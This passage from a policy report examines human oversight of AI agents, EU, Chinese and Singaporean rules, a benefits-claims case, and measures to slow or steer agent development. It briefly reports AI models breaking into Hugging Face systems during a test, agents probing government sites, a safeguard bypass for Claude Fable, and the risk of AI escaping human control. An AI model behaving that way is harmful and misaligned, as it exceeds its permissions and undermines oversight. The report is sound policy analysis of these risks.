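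Practice without automation has better support, though the evidence comes from an older kind of automation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. At first, participants missed many of the system's failures. Some then took over the engine task for ten minutes before handing it back, and afterwards they noticed significantly more failures than people who had left it automated throughout. An employer could similarly have staff do some cases from scratch each week, or rotate them between assisted and unassisted work.

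An employer can also measure oversight directly by planting errors. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. If a company slips 100 known errors into its agent's work and reviewers catch 60, it can estimate that they catch 60% of similar errors, give or take about ten percentage points. The customs calculation had to assume this catch rate. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble the real ones, since a screener who notices an obvious weapon may still miss an unfamiliar one.

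IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take. A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything or that the agent is rarely wrong. Planting errors for reviewers to catch helps to distinguish the two. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people change their behaviour to suit a target; reviewers with a quota of objections, for example, will raise objections just to meet it.

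None of this helps if the reviewer cannot stop the action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) says a working checkpoint needs a limit on what the agent may do alone, a review that comes before the consequences, an independent basis for judgement and the power to stop the action. A reviewer who sees only the agent's own summary lacks an independent basis, as the participant with the pizza order discovered. Stop buttons and rollbacks also have limits, because some consequential actions may be impossible to reverse (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). For example, switching off a bank's agent does not recover customer records it has already emailed to a stranger.

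### Does a human reviewer mainly take the blame?

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In 2022 he argued that people generally cannot do the job that most of these policies give them. He also thought the policies did harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to adopt, and by shifting responsibility from the officials who bought a system and the company that built it to the employee who oversees it.

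A caseworker who has to approve 400 of an agent's recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, if she takes no breaks. If she approves a wrongful refusal, her employer can blame her because she signed it, even though the employer set the workload. It is also possible that nobody is held responsible. In SiliconANGLE's *Why 'human in the loop' falls short* (2026), the consultant Jason Bloomberg describes "accountability laundering", in which everyone involved can plausibly blame someone else.

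Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) also argues that human monitoring is not enough on its own.

His criticism is strongest against rules that only require a person to be present. A named reviewer can still help the person affected, who can ask the reviewer to give reasons and correct the record. But the reviewer needs enough time, information and authority to change the result, and an employer can check all three before the agent handles its first case.

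### What do the rules in the EU, China and Singapore require?

| Rule | What it asks for | Who chooses which actions need a person's approval | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems that people can understand, override and stop | Mostly the companies and agencies that build or use the system | Binding law, but these duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest |
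| China's Implementation Opinions | Clear limits on what an agent may decide, with or without the user's authorisation | Not settled; regulators decide where agents are allowed in sensitive sectors | Government policy, which seems to need further rules to bind companies directly |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Approval before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and audits of the reviewers | The organisation that uses the agent | Voluntary guidance |

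The EU has the firmest rules on human oversight, but they do not apply yet. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who receives public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can monitor them, interpret their output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. A related article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

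Article 14 of the EU AI Act reserves hardly any decisions for people. It comes closest with systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. In most other cases, a company can comply by making intervention possible, even if people rarely intervene.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for high-risk uses such as hiring and benefits as 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for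 the delay was to give companies the technical standards and guidelines they need to turn the law into working procedures.

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, covers part of the gap. Since 2018 it has given people a right, with some exceptions, not to face decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision when a lender relies heavily on the score. Having someone sign whatever the software recommends therefore may not exempt an organisation from the rule.

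On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies issued the Implementation Opinions on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a translation. Point 6 calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may take, decisions an agent may take once the user authorises them, and decisions it may take by itself. The user keeps the final say and the right to know what the agent does. But point 6 gives no examples, so a developer cannot tell from it whether an agent may pay a £40 bill without asking.

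Sources differ on whether the Opinions are legally binding. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them guidelines, while Geopolitechs writes that sensitive sectors "will face" filing requirements, testing and product recalls. The document's wording better supports Xinhua's description. Chinese ministries normally use "opinions" to set policy and direct other officials, and the points on safety specify no fines or deadlines. Filing, testing and recalls are to follow existing laws and standards. The ministries also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, so the Opinions could lead to binding duties without creating them directly.

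Singapore gives the most practical advice but the least legal protection. SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* describes the country's framework, launched on 22 January 2026, as a set of guidelines. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent actions becomes impractical at scale. It recommends requiring approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and at any other points the user chooses. If the approval system fails or no supervisor can be reached, the agent should not act.

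The May 2026 version adds examples from companies, including Dayos, which automates business software. Dayos sorts requests to its own IT department by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo the mistake, and whether a person could realistically review the work. Its agent handles the safest 60% alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. The agent suggests fixes for another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, and an engineer approves them. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in software licences but gives no error rates, so the example is better evidence that such a scheme is workable than that it is safe.

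### An agent that handles benefit claims

Suppose a government agency wants an agent to process claims for housing benefit. The agent can read applications, compare them with tax and rent records, request missing documents, calculate awards and send payments. It could also refuse claims, reduce payments and report people for fraud.

In the EU, this would be a high-risk use. From December 2027 the developer would have to build the agent so that people could override it, and the agency would have to appoint competent people to oversee it. Article 14 would not require an official to examine every refusal. Singapore's framework would probably recommend that a person approve refusals, since losing housing support is a high-stakes outcome, but the agency could ignore the advice.

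China's three-part division gives the final say to the user, which makes sense for a personal shopping agent but fits a benefits office awkwardly. There the user is presumably an official, and the person with the most to lose may never use the agent. If the claimant counted as the user instead, she would have the final say over her own claim. A rule for public services therefore has to protect the people a decision affects, whoever operates the agent.

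Four criteria can help the agency decide which decisions to reserve for officials. The first is reversibility, which the agency should judge by the effects on the claimant rather than by whether it can correct its own records. An official can easily restore a cancelled payment, but if the claimant has lost her home after six weeks without the money, repaying it will not get her home back.

An agent can repeat one mistake across an entire country. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, compared benefit payments with yearly income spread evenly over the year. If someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits while out of work for the other half, averaging her $26,000 over 26 fortnights made it look as if she had earned $1,000 in every fortnight that she claimed. The government eventually dropped or repaid debts affecting more than 400,000 people.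 An official who checked the sums one case at a time could have found every calculation correct, because the error was in the rule. Decisions about the rule therefore need people with the legal knowledge and authority to change it.

The third criterion is whether the decision affects someone's rights. Someone who loses income or faces an accusation of fraud has a strong claim to hear the reasons and respond to a person who can change the outcome. This holds even if the agent makes slightly fewer mistakes than officials. Eligible applicants also have an interest in speed, so the agency should not delay straightforward awards just to treat every case alike.

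Finally, the official has to be able to judge the case. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a risk-scoring system selected claims for officials to examine. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no explanation of why a claim had scored high, so they had little information beyond the score itself when they reviewed it.

| Decision | Can the agency undo a mistake? | What a mistake could cost | Who should decide |
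|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a missing payslip | Yes | A short delay | The agent |
| Grant a claim that matches official records | Mostly, by correcting later payments | Public money | The agent, with officials checking a random sample |
| Refuse or reduce a claim | Only partly | The claimant's income or home | An official, before the decision takes effect |
| Accuse a claimant of fraud | Hardly | Income, reputation and possibly a prosecution | An official who investigates from the original evidence |
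| Change how the agent calculates income | Hardly, once it has affected thousands of people | Many people's income at once | Senior officials and lawyers, after testing and public scrutiny |

Automatic awards can put claimants in debt. If the agent overpays a claimant for a year and the agency then demands the money back, she may be unable to repay it. The agency could avoid this by bearing the cost of its own errors whenever the claimant gave honest information.

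Reserving refusals for officials also makes careful review affordable. If an agency receives 10,000 claims a week and each takes 20 minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 3,300 hours, or 95 officials working 35 hours a week. If the agent recommends refusing or reducing 15% of claims, reviewing only those takes 500 hours, or about 14 officials. With a budget for two officials, the agency would know in advance that they would have less than three minutes per case, too little to read the files properly.

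Officials who see only the claims an agent proposes to refuse may gradually forget what an ordinary claim looks like. Each official should therefore decide some claims from the original documents, without seeing the agent's recommendation. This would also let the agency compare the officials' decisions with the agent's. Officials should not have targets for how many cases they close.

Frontline staff can probably do this better than a separate AI oversight office. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025), which draws on interviews about public bodies, concludes that agents produce too many events for staff to keep referring them to another department. It argues for continuous oversight within the departments that use the agents, with some central supervision. A central team could plant the test errors and look for patterns across offices, such as a sudden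 rise in refusals among self-employed claimants.

The hardest cases are decisions that affect someone's rights when no official can judge the agent's recommendation. Requiring an official's signature would give the claimant very little protection. The agency can give officials the evidence and time they lack, or replace the agent's method with one they can follow. If tests show that officials still miss most wrongful refusals, they should go back to deciding those claims themselves and use the agent only to collect documents.

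## Which measures could slow the spread of agents, and what happened when they were tried?

A benefits office can decide which claims its own agent may refuse, but it cannot stop a fraudster or a foreign government from running a similar agent. To slow the spread of agents more widely, a government or company has to control something that every agent needs and only a few suppliers provide.

### Five points of control

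An agent needs chips to run on and a trained model. It either uses the model through a developer's service or runs a downloaded copy of the weights (the model's trained parameters). To do much beyond its own computer, it also needs accounts, such as an email address or a payment card.

| Point of control | Who controls it | What it mainly limits | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Chipmakers, cloud companies and governments that license exports | How many organisations can train leading models; how many agents can run at once | Smuggling, renting chips abroad, making do with older ones |
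| Training | The few companies that can afford it, and their governments | How capable the best agents are | Copying a stronger model's answers, improving an older model |
| Release of weights | The developer, until it publishes them | How many people can run an agent that no supplier can switch off | Theft, or waiting for another developer to publish |
| Access through a service | The developer or a cloud company | How many agents are in use, and who has the best ones | False identities, a rival's service, an open-weight model |
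| Accounts and payments | Banks, shops, email providers and websites | What agents can do, including agents nobody controls | Borrowed accounts, stolen cards, cryptocurrency |

Hardly anyone can afford enough chips to train a leading model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Export controls can therefore hold back a foreign competitor, but they do nothing about a person who needs only a few chips. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner contrasts eight chips in a basement with the hundreds of thousands that a leading data centre may contain.

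Companies that want to sell chips abroad often argue that China will supply whatever the United States withholds. Toner dismissed this argument in an 80,000 Hours interview, when discussing a reported plan to send hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates. She agreed with her interviewer that China could not make such chips, though that may change as Chinese factories improve.

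Limits on training are hard to set because developers keep getting more capable models from the same computing power. By Epoch AI's estimates, a ban on training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> calculations would have blocked OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released in August 2025 and took about 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The ban would have allowed Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released less than six months later, which took about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, less than a tenth as much. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index of overall capability, against 150 for GPT-5. Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, but even a large error would leave Kimi K2.5 well within the limit. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to stop capability from rising.

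They would also have to count later improvements to a finished model. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. Its page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the gains, including a more than doubled score on tests of exploiting software flaws, to further training. Developers can also take a shortcut called distillation, which means training their model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

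Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave selected security companies early access. In the United States, the White House's voluntary review of models for cyber risk reportedly did not cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

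A company that offers its model only as a service can close an account in seconds, but the customer can open one with a competitor. The company can also make some uses more expensive. Anthropic stopped people from using their Claude subscriptions to run OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into an agent. Huxiu's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026) reports that costs doubled for users who switched to paying Anthropic by the amount of text processed. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, admitted that he had relied too heavily on one company's models.

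Banks and websites can still restrict an agent that runs on a downloaded model. If a bank requires a named owner for every account, an agent without an owner will struggle to pay for its own computing. But an agent using a willing person's card looks much like that person shopping online, so account rules are more useful against agents with no human backer than against agents run by criminals.

### How long is the adaptation buffer?

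Toner thinks governments trying to prevent misuse should make better use of a temporary delay rather than aim for permanent restriction. She calls the time between a capability's appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. During that time people know what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can prepare for it.

Her argument depends on the fact that matching any fixed level of performance becomes cheaper over time, even as training the best model of the day becomes more expensive. She asks readers to imagine that a bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had also urged governments to prepare society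 for advanced AI, because controlling its spread becomes less feasible as more developers can build it.

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough estimate of the buffer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the American government's CAISI and Epoch have all measured this lag.

| Measurement | Ability tested | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
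| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The 2026 figures suggest that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* found that the gap had narrowed since 2025, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate at the long end of that range, so it isn't clear that the gap is still shrinking. The CAISI figures come from comparing the release dates of models that performed similarly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December overall and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February on cyber tasks.

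Some tests suggest that open-weight models take longer to match closed ones in the most dangerous skills. In July, the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on 41 tasks that involved attacking real software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks.

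Three months later Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in its code but had not yet sent them to users. Working from a fix is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. Still, a defender who repairs software in public may have only days before somebody can exploit the flaw, however far open models trail in general.

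Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the release of open models that match the frontier, and researchers can forecast dangerous abilities earlier. If researchers see an ability coming three months before the first model has it, and open models match that model six months after it appears, defenders have nine months to prepare. Her suggestions for using the time include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and helping power and water companies improve their security. Six months may be enough to fix a web browser, but a hospital will probably need longer to replace old machines that nobody can update.

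She does not promise that this will work. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking. She is also less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, because people have far less experience of coping with that than with dangerous tools in the wrong hands.

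### From $1,000 to $10

A capability can be available to anyone and still cost too much for most people to use. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. If that rate applied to a task that costs $1,000 today, the cost after *t* months would be

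*C* = $1,000 × 13<sup>−*t*/12</sup>

The task would cost about $77 after one year and $10 after about 22 months, since 13<sup>*t*/12</sup> = 100 gives *t* = 12 × ln 100 / ln 13. At that price, a gang with $10,000 could make 1,000 attempts instead of ten.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found yearly falls of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold on two mathematics tests, and other work that found falls of 10- to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance.

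| Yearly fall in cost | Months until a $1,000 task costs $10 |
|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | 47 |
| 13-fold | 22 |
| 24.5-fold | 17 |
| 1,000-fold | 8 |

All these rates come from benchmarks, and the cost of long, messy jobs could fall more slowly. But AISI's price comparison shows that customers can already save money by waiting for an open model. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

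### OpenClaw in China

OpenClaw in China is a rare case of officials trying to restrict an agent that many people wanted. Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published OpenClaw in November 2025. The user chooses a language model, and OpenClaw supplies the rest of the agent, including connections to email and calendars. It runs on the user's own computer, often with broad access to files.

By March 2026 the program had become a craze, which people called "raising lobsters" after its red lobster logo. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) describes nearly 1,000 people, many of them students or retirees, queuing outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen one Friday to have its engineers install the program on their laptops. Other engineers charged 500 yuan ($72) to install it on site. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) cites a security company's count of 85,000 active copies in China in mid-March,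 compared with 48,900 in the United States.

Local governments encouraged the craze. Gordon reports that Shenzhen's Longgang district offered one-owner companies up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). The district also drafted a subsidy of up to 2 million yuan for OpenClaw applications. The city of Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for uses in robotics and industry.

China's central government warned state-owned companies and government agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* describes this as a warning, despite its headline. The central bank issued a more general warning, calling for a "proactive yet prudent" approach to AI in finance. The industry ministry published security guidelines for other users through its vulnerability database, advising them to install only the latest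 official version, grant as few permissions as possible and keep activity logs switched on.

None of this stopped companies from promoting similar agents. Tencent, MiniMax and Moonshot had their own versions, and SenseTime connected its office assistant to OpenClaw the day after the warning to state bodies became public. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment* shows people at another Tencent installation event on 21 March, ten days after the first reports of the warning.

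Interest then fell quickly. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that by early April, people who had made money installing OpenClaw were charging to remove it or recover files it had deleted. Weekly downloads from one of the main software libraries passed 1.5 million in mid-March but were back to their pre-craze level by the end of August. Visits to OpenClaw's project page fell from a peak of about 28.8 million to under 10 million. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that by then the United States had more copies running than China.

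Beijing's warning to its officials could have contributed, since China later fell behind the United States. But the download and visitor figures cover users worldwide, most of whom had no reason to care about the warning. Capelouto attributes the decline in China mainly to how difficult the program was to use and the cost of the text its models processed. 快科技's *可能是史上最火的AI产品 OpenClaw小龙虾热度几乎归零* (2026) adds that Chinese companies had released agents that were easier to use. Its evidence for the collapse is Google search data, which is a poor measure of interest in China because the government blocks Google there.

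The restriction may well have kept OpenClaw off many government computers, though no published figures show how many offices complied. It did not noticeably slow the spread of agents among the public. People who gave up OpenClaw could switch to a Chinese product, and Huxiu counts 83 investments in Chinese agent companies in the first half of 2026, up 131% from a year earlier. The switch may still have made agents easier to control, because a Chinese company that hosts an agent can turn it off when officials ask. No company can do that when the agent runs on someone's own laptop with a downloaded model.

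### When a developer holds back

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners with access, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft. At least 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received it, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long and wanted defenders to have them first, reasoning that closely resembles Toner's.

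Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI had already made GPT-5.5 available to paying developers on 23 April. AISI counts GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has observed. Anthropic's caution gave some defenders a useful head start, including time to repair the flaw in OpenBSD. If GPT-5.5 is a fair comparison, it delayed the wide release of such abilities by about two weeks. There is little sign that it reduced the number of agents in use.

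On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the American government ordered Anthropic to deny the model and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, to all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls of its kind. Digital Policy Alert records that the Commerce Department ended it on 30 June.

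Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials seemed worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find, and that officials had given no written details. The episode shows how quickly a government can act when a model is available only as a service. But customers could still use Anthropic's older models or switch to a competitor. Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.2 that same week and, according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), advertised it as a model no government could take away.

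OpenAI held back earlier, during training. After its models broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face during a test, it paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to its research and estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

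By 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that had raised its concerns. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. For people who wanted that plan, a shortage of computing power was a more direct obstacle than the pause in training.

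OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting the training of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as its second pause in three months. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". By 17 November Epoch had tested the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work.

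Both pauses slowed OpenAI's work, but there is no evidence that either slowed the adoption of agents. People kept using the models already on sale, and rivals kept training their own. The pauses may still have made later agents safer, which was their stated purpose.

A pause by one leading developer could shorten the adaptation buffer. Suppose OpenAI would reach a dangerous capability in January and an open-weight developer would match it in July. If only OpenAI pauses, for two months, the capability appears in March and is still free to download in July, so defenders have four months to prepare instead of six. The buffer might not shrink if the open-weight developer relies on copying OpenAI's models through distillation, because its release would be delayed too. Whether an American pause helps therefore depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation, which outsiders can't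 easily measure.

### Would binding limits work?

Some company leaders now want their competitors to slow down with them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with his staff in September, though Siddiqui notes that it may be difficult to get rivals to agree. A law could require companies in one country to pause.

Three major proposals were before the US Congress at the start of December 2026, and none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

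| Proposal | What sets it apart | Likely effect on the spread of agents |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Small, unless officials often block models |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Delays new models; leaves existing agents alone |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm to others, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Could slow development itself, and make careless use more expensive |

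Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At Epoch's rate, the cost of a given level of performance would fall about 47-fold in that time. Approval before release would also work much better for closed models than for open ones, because a developer can withdraw a closed model if officials later find a problem. The MONITOR Act would therefore be most useful if its approval rules covered open weights, including those that foreign developers publish, but American officials cannot easily block a download from abroad.

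*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to check that members comply. The treaty would keep today's safe applications available, so it would hold back more capable agents without reducing the use of current ones. OpenAI has endorsed the looser idea that countries should take compatible approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

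Supporters of binding limits can argue that regulators would have only a few organisations to watch. A company that spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing cannot easily hide or move, and it depends on chips that very few factories can make. A rule that applies to all its rivals also removes its best excuse for continuing, which is that they would overtake it if it stopped. One large developer obeyed the June order within hours, even though it thought the government was wrong. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear legal process.

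Opponents can answer that the United States would mainly be restraining itself. The best Chinese models are only months behind, and Axios reported in August that Chinese developers were pressing ahead while some American companies slowed their releases. If Congress blocked a new American model, customers abroad could soon download something similar, and so could Americans unless the law stopped them. Investors and engineers might follow the customers. Enforcing a wider ban would be difficult, too. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is scarce.

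The objection is convincing for agents at today's level of ability, which people can already run from downloaded weights, but weaker for agents more capable than any that exist. A Chinese developer that matches American models six months late, perhaps partly by training on their answers, has not shown that it could advance as fast if it were in the lead, with fewer advanced chips. An American limit might therefore delay the most capable agents even without China's agreement. Nobody knows how long the delay would be, and the American government would give up some of its lead.

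A narrower agreement might be easier to reach. In a dialogue run by Brookings and Tsinghua University since 2019, American and Chinese experts have examined whether the two countries could cooperate against the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists. Both governments have computer networks to protect, so they could agree, for example, that developers must wait four months before publishing the weights of any model with strong hacking skills, and let defenders use it in the meantime. That would lengthen a six-month buffer by two-thirds, whereas Z.ai's two-week delay lengthened it by about 8%. The agreement would fail if a developer in a third country published the weights of a similarly capable model sooner, but for now very few companies outside the United States and China could do that.

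## Can AI development be steered towards less autonomous systems?

An agreement to hold back open weights for four months would give defenders time, but developers would keep building agents. Steering would change what they build. Supporters of steering want highly capable AI that leaves the important decisions to people. They disagree about which feature makes an agent too dangerous, and a rule aimed at one feature can miss systems that a rule aimed at another would cover.

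### Which feature should a rule restrict?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues against developing agents that write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. Its authors, who worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, rank systems by how much the model controls what a program does. In the simplest system, the program only prints the model's answer. A router lets the model choose between paths that a programmer has written. With tool calls, the model chooses which function to run and what inputs to give it, and in a multi-step agent it also decides whether to take another step. People wrote every function the model can use in these systems, whereas a fully autonomous agent can write and run new ones.

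The difference matters most for security. A developer who doesn't want a customer-service agent to send records to strangers can leave out any function that would do so. But if the agent can write its own programs, it may create the missing function, so the developer has to foresee every way it might do that.

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products, industry surveys and news reports, and judged how 14 values, from accuracy to privacy, fare as autonomy increases. They found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. But their review lists efficiency and assistance among the things autonomy can improve. Their conclusion therefore holds only if semi-autonomous agents already provide most of those gains, and they did not measure whether this is so. Their rule is also hard to apply to coding agents, whose purpose is to write and run new code. A coding agent on a sealed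 test machine stays within limits, while the same agent with its user's passwords and an open internet connection may not. In practice the rule would probably govern how firms contain such agents.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five levels of autonomy, defined by the user's role rather than the agent's code, and proposes certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may work. A developer would give an outside body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute or the nonprofit evaluator METR, a private copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent never exceeds, say, Level 3. The body would run its own tests before issuing a certificate that other developers and agents could read. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment. If the developer added a tool for editing databases, for example, the certificate could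 lapse until the body rechecked the agent.

In the proposed test, the agent first attempts tasks without help. If it succeeds often enough, it counts as Level 5. Otherwise the testers add approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes. This measures how much help an agent needs, which can differ from how independently it acts. A shopping agent that buys things without asking and gets half of them wrong would fail the unaided round, so it might receive a lower level than a reliable agent that asks just as rarely. Testers could correct for this by also counting the actions an agent takes without asking.

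The "user" in this framework may be another AI agent, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants people to make the decisions. A company could comply with a Level 4 certificate by having one agent approve another's payments, unless the law separately required a human approver.

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. Developers could still build systems that lack at least one of these properties. A protein-folding program is intelligent but narrow, and it takes no action. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. Aguirre thinks that powerful tools of this kind could provide most of what people want from AI, including medical research. Mitchell and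 colleagues would accept even human-level general AI if people kept some control over it.

Aguirre would enforce his limits mainly through controls on computing power and through liability. Governments would prohibit training runs that use more than 10<sup>27</sup> calculations, about 15 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, and cap how fast a system may run. Developers of permitted systems that are strong in all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they pay for harm even if they were careful. Systems that lack one of the properties would get lighter treatment. Governments would have to keep lowering the training limit. The liability rule would not need such updates, but courts would have to decide how general a system must be before the rule applies.

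The proposals would treat some products very differently:

| System | Mitchell and colleagues | Autonomy certificate | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-folding program | Acceptable | Level 1 at most | Acceptable |
| Shopping agent that pays by itself, using only functions its maker wrote | Acceptable, but riskier than a simpler tool | Level 5 | Acceptable, because it is narrow |
| Coding agent with open internet access and nobody supervising it | Nobody should build it | Level 5 | Strict liability, if it is highly capable across many fields |

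The shopping agent and the coding agent get the same certificate, although the coding agent could do far more damage. A regulator that used certificates would also need rules about the tools agents can use.

### An AI that predicts instead of acting

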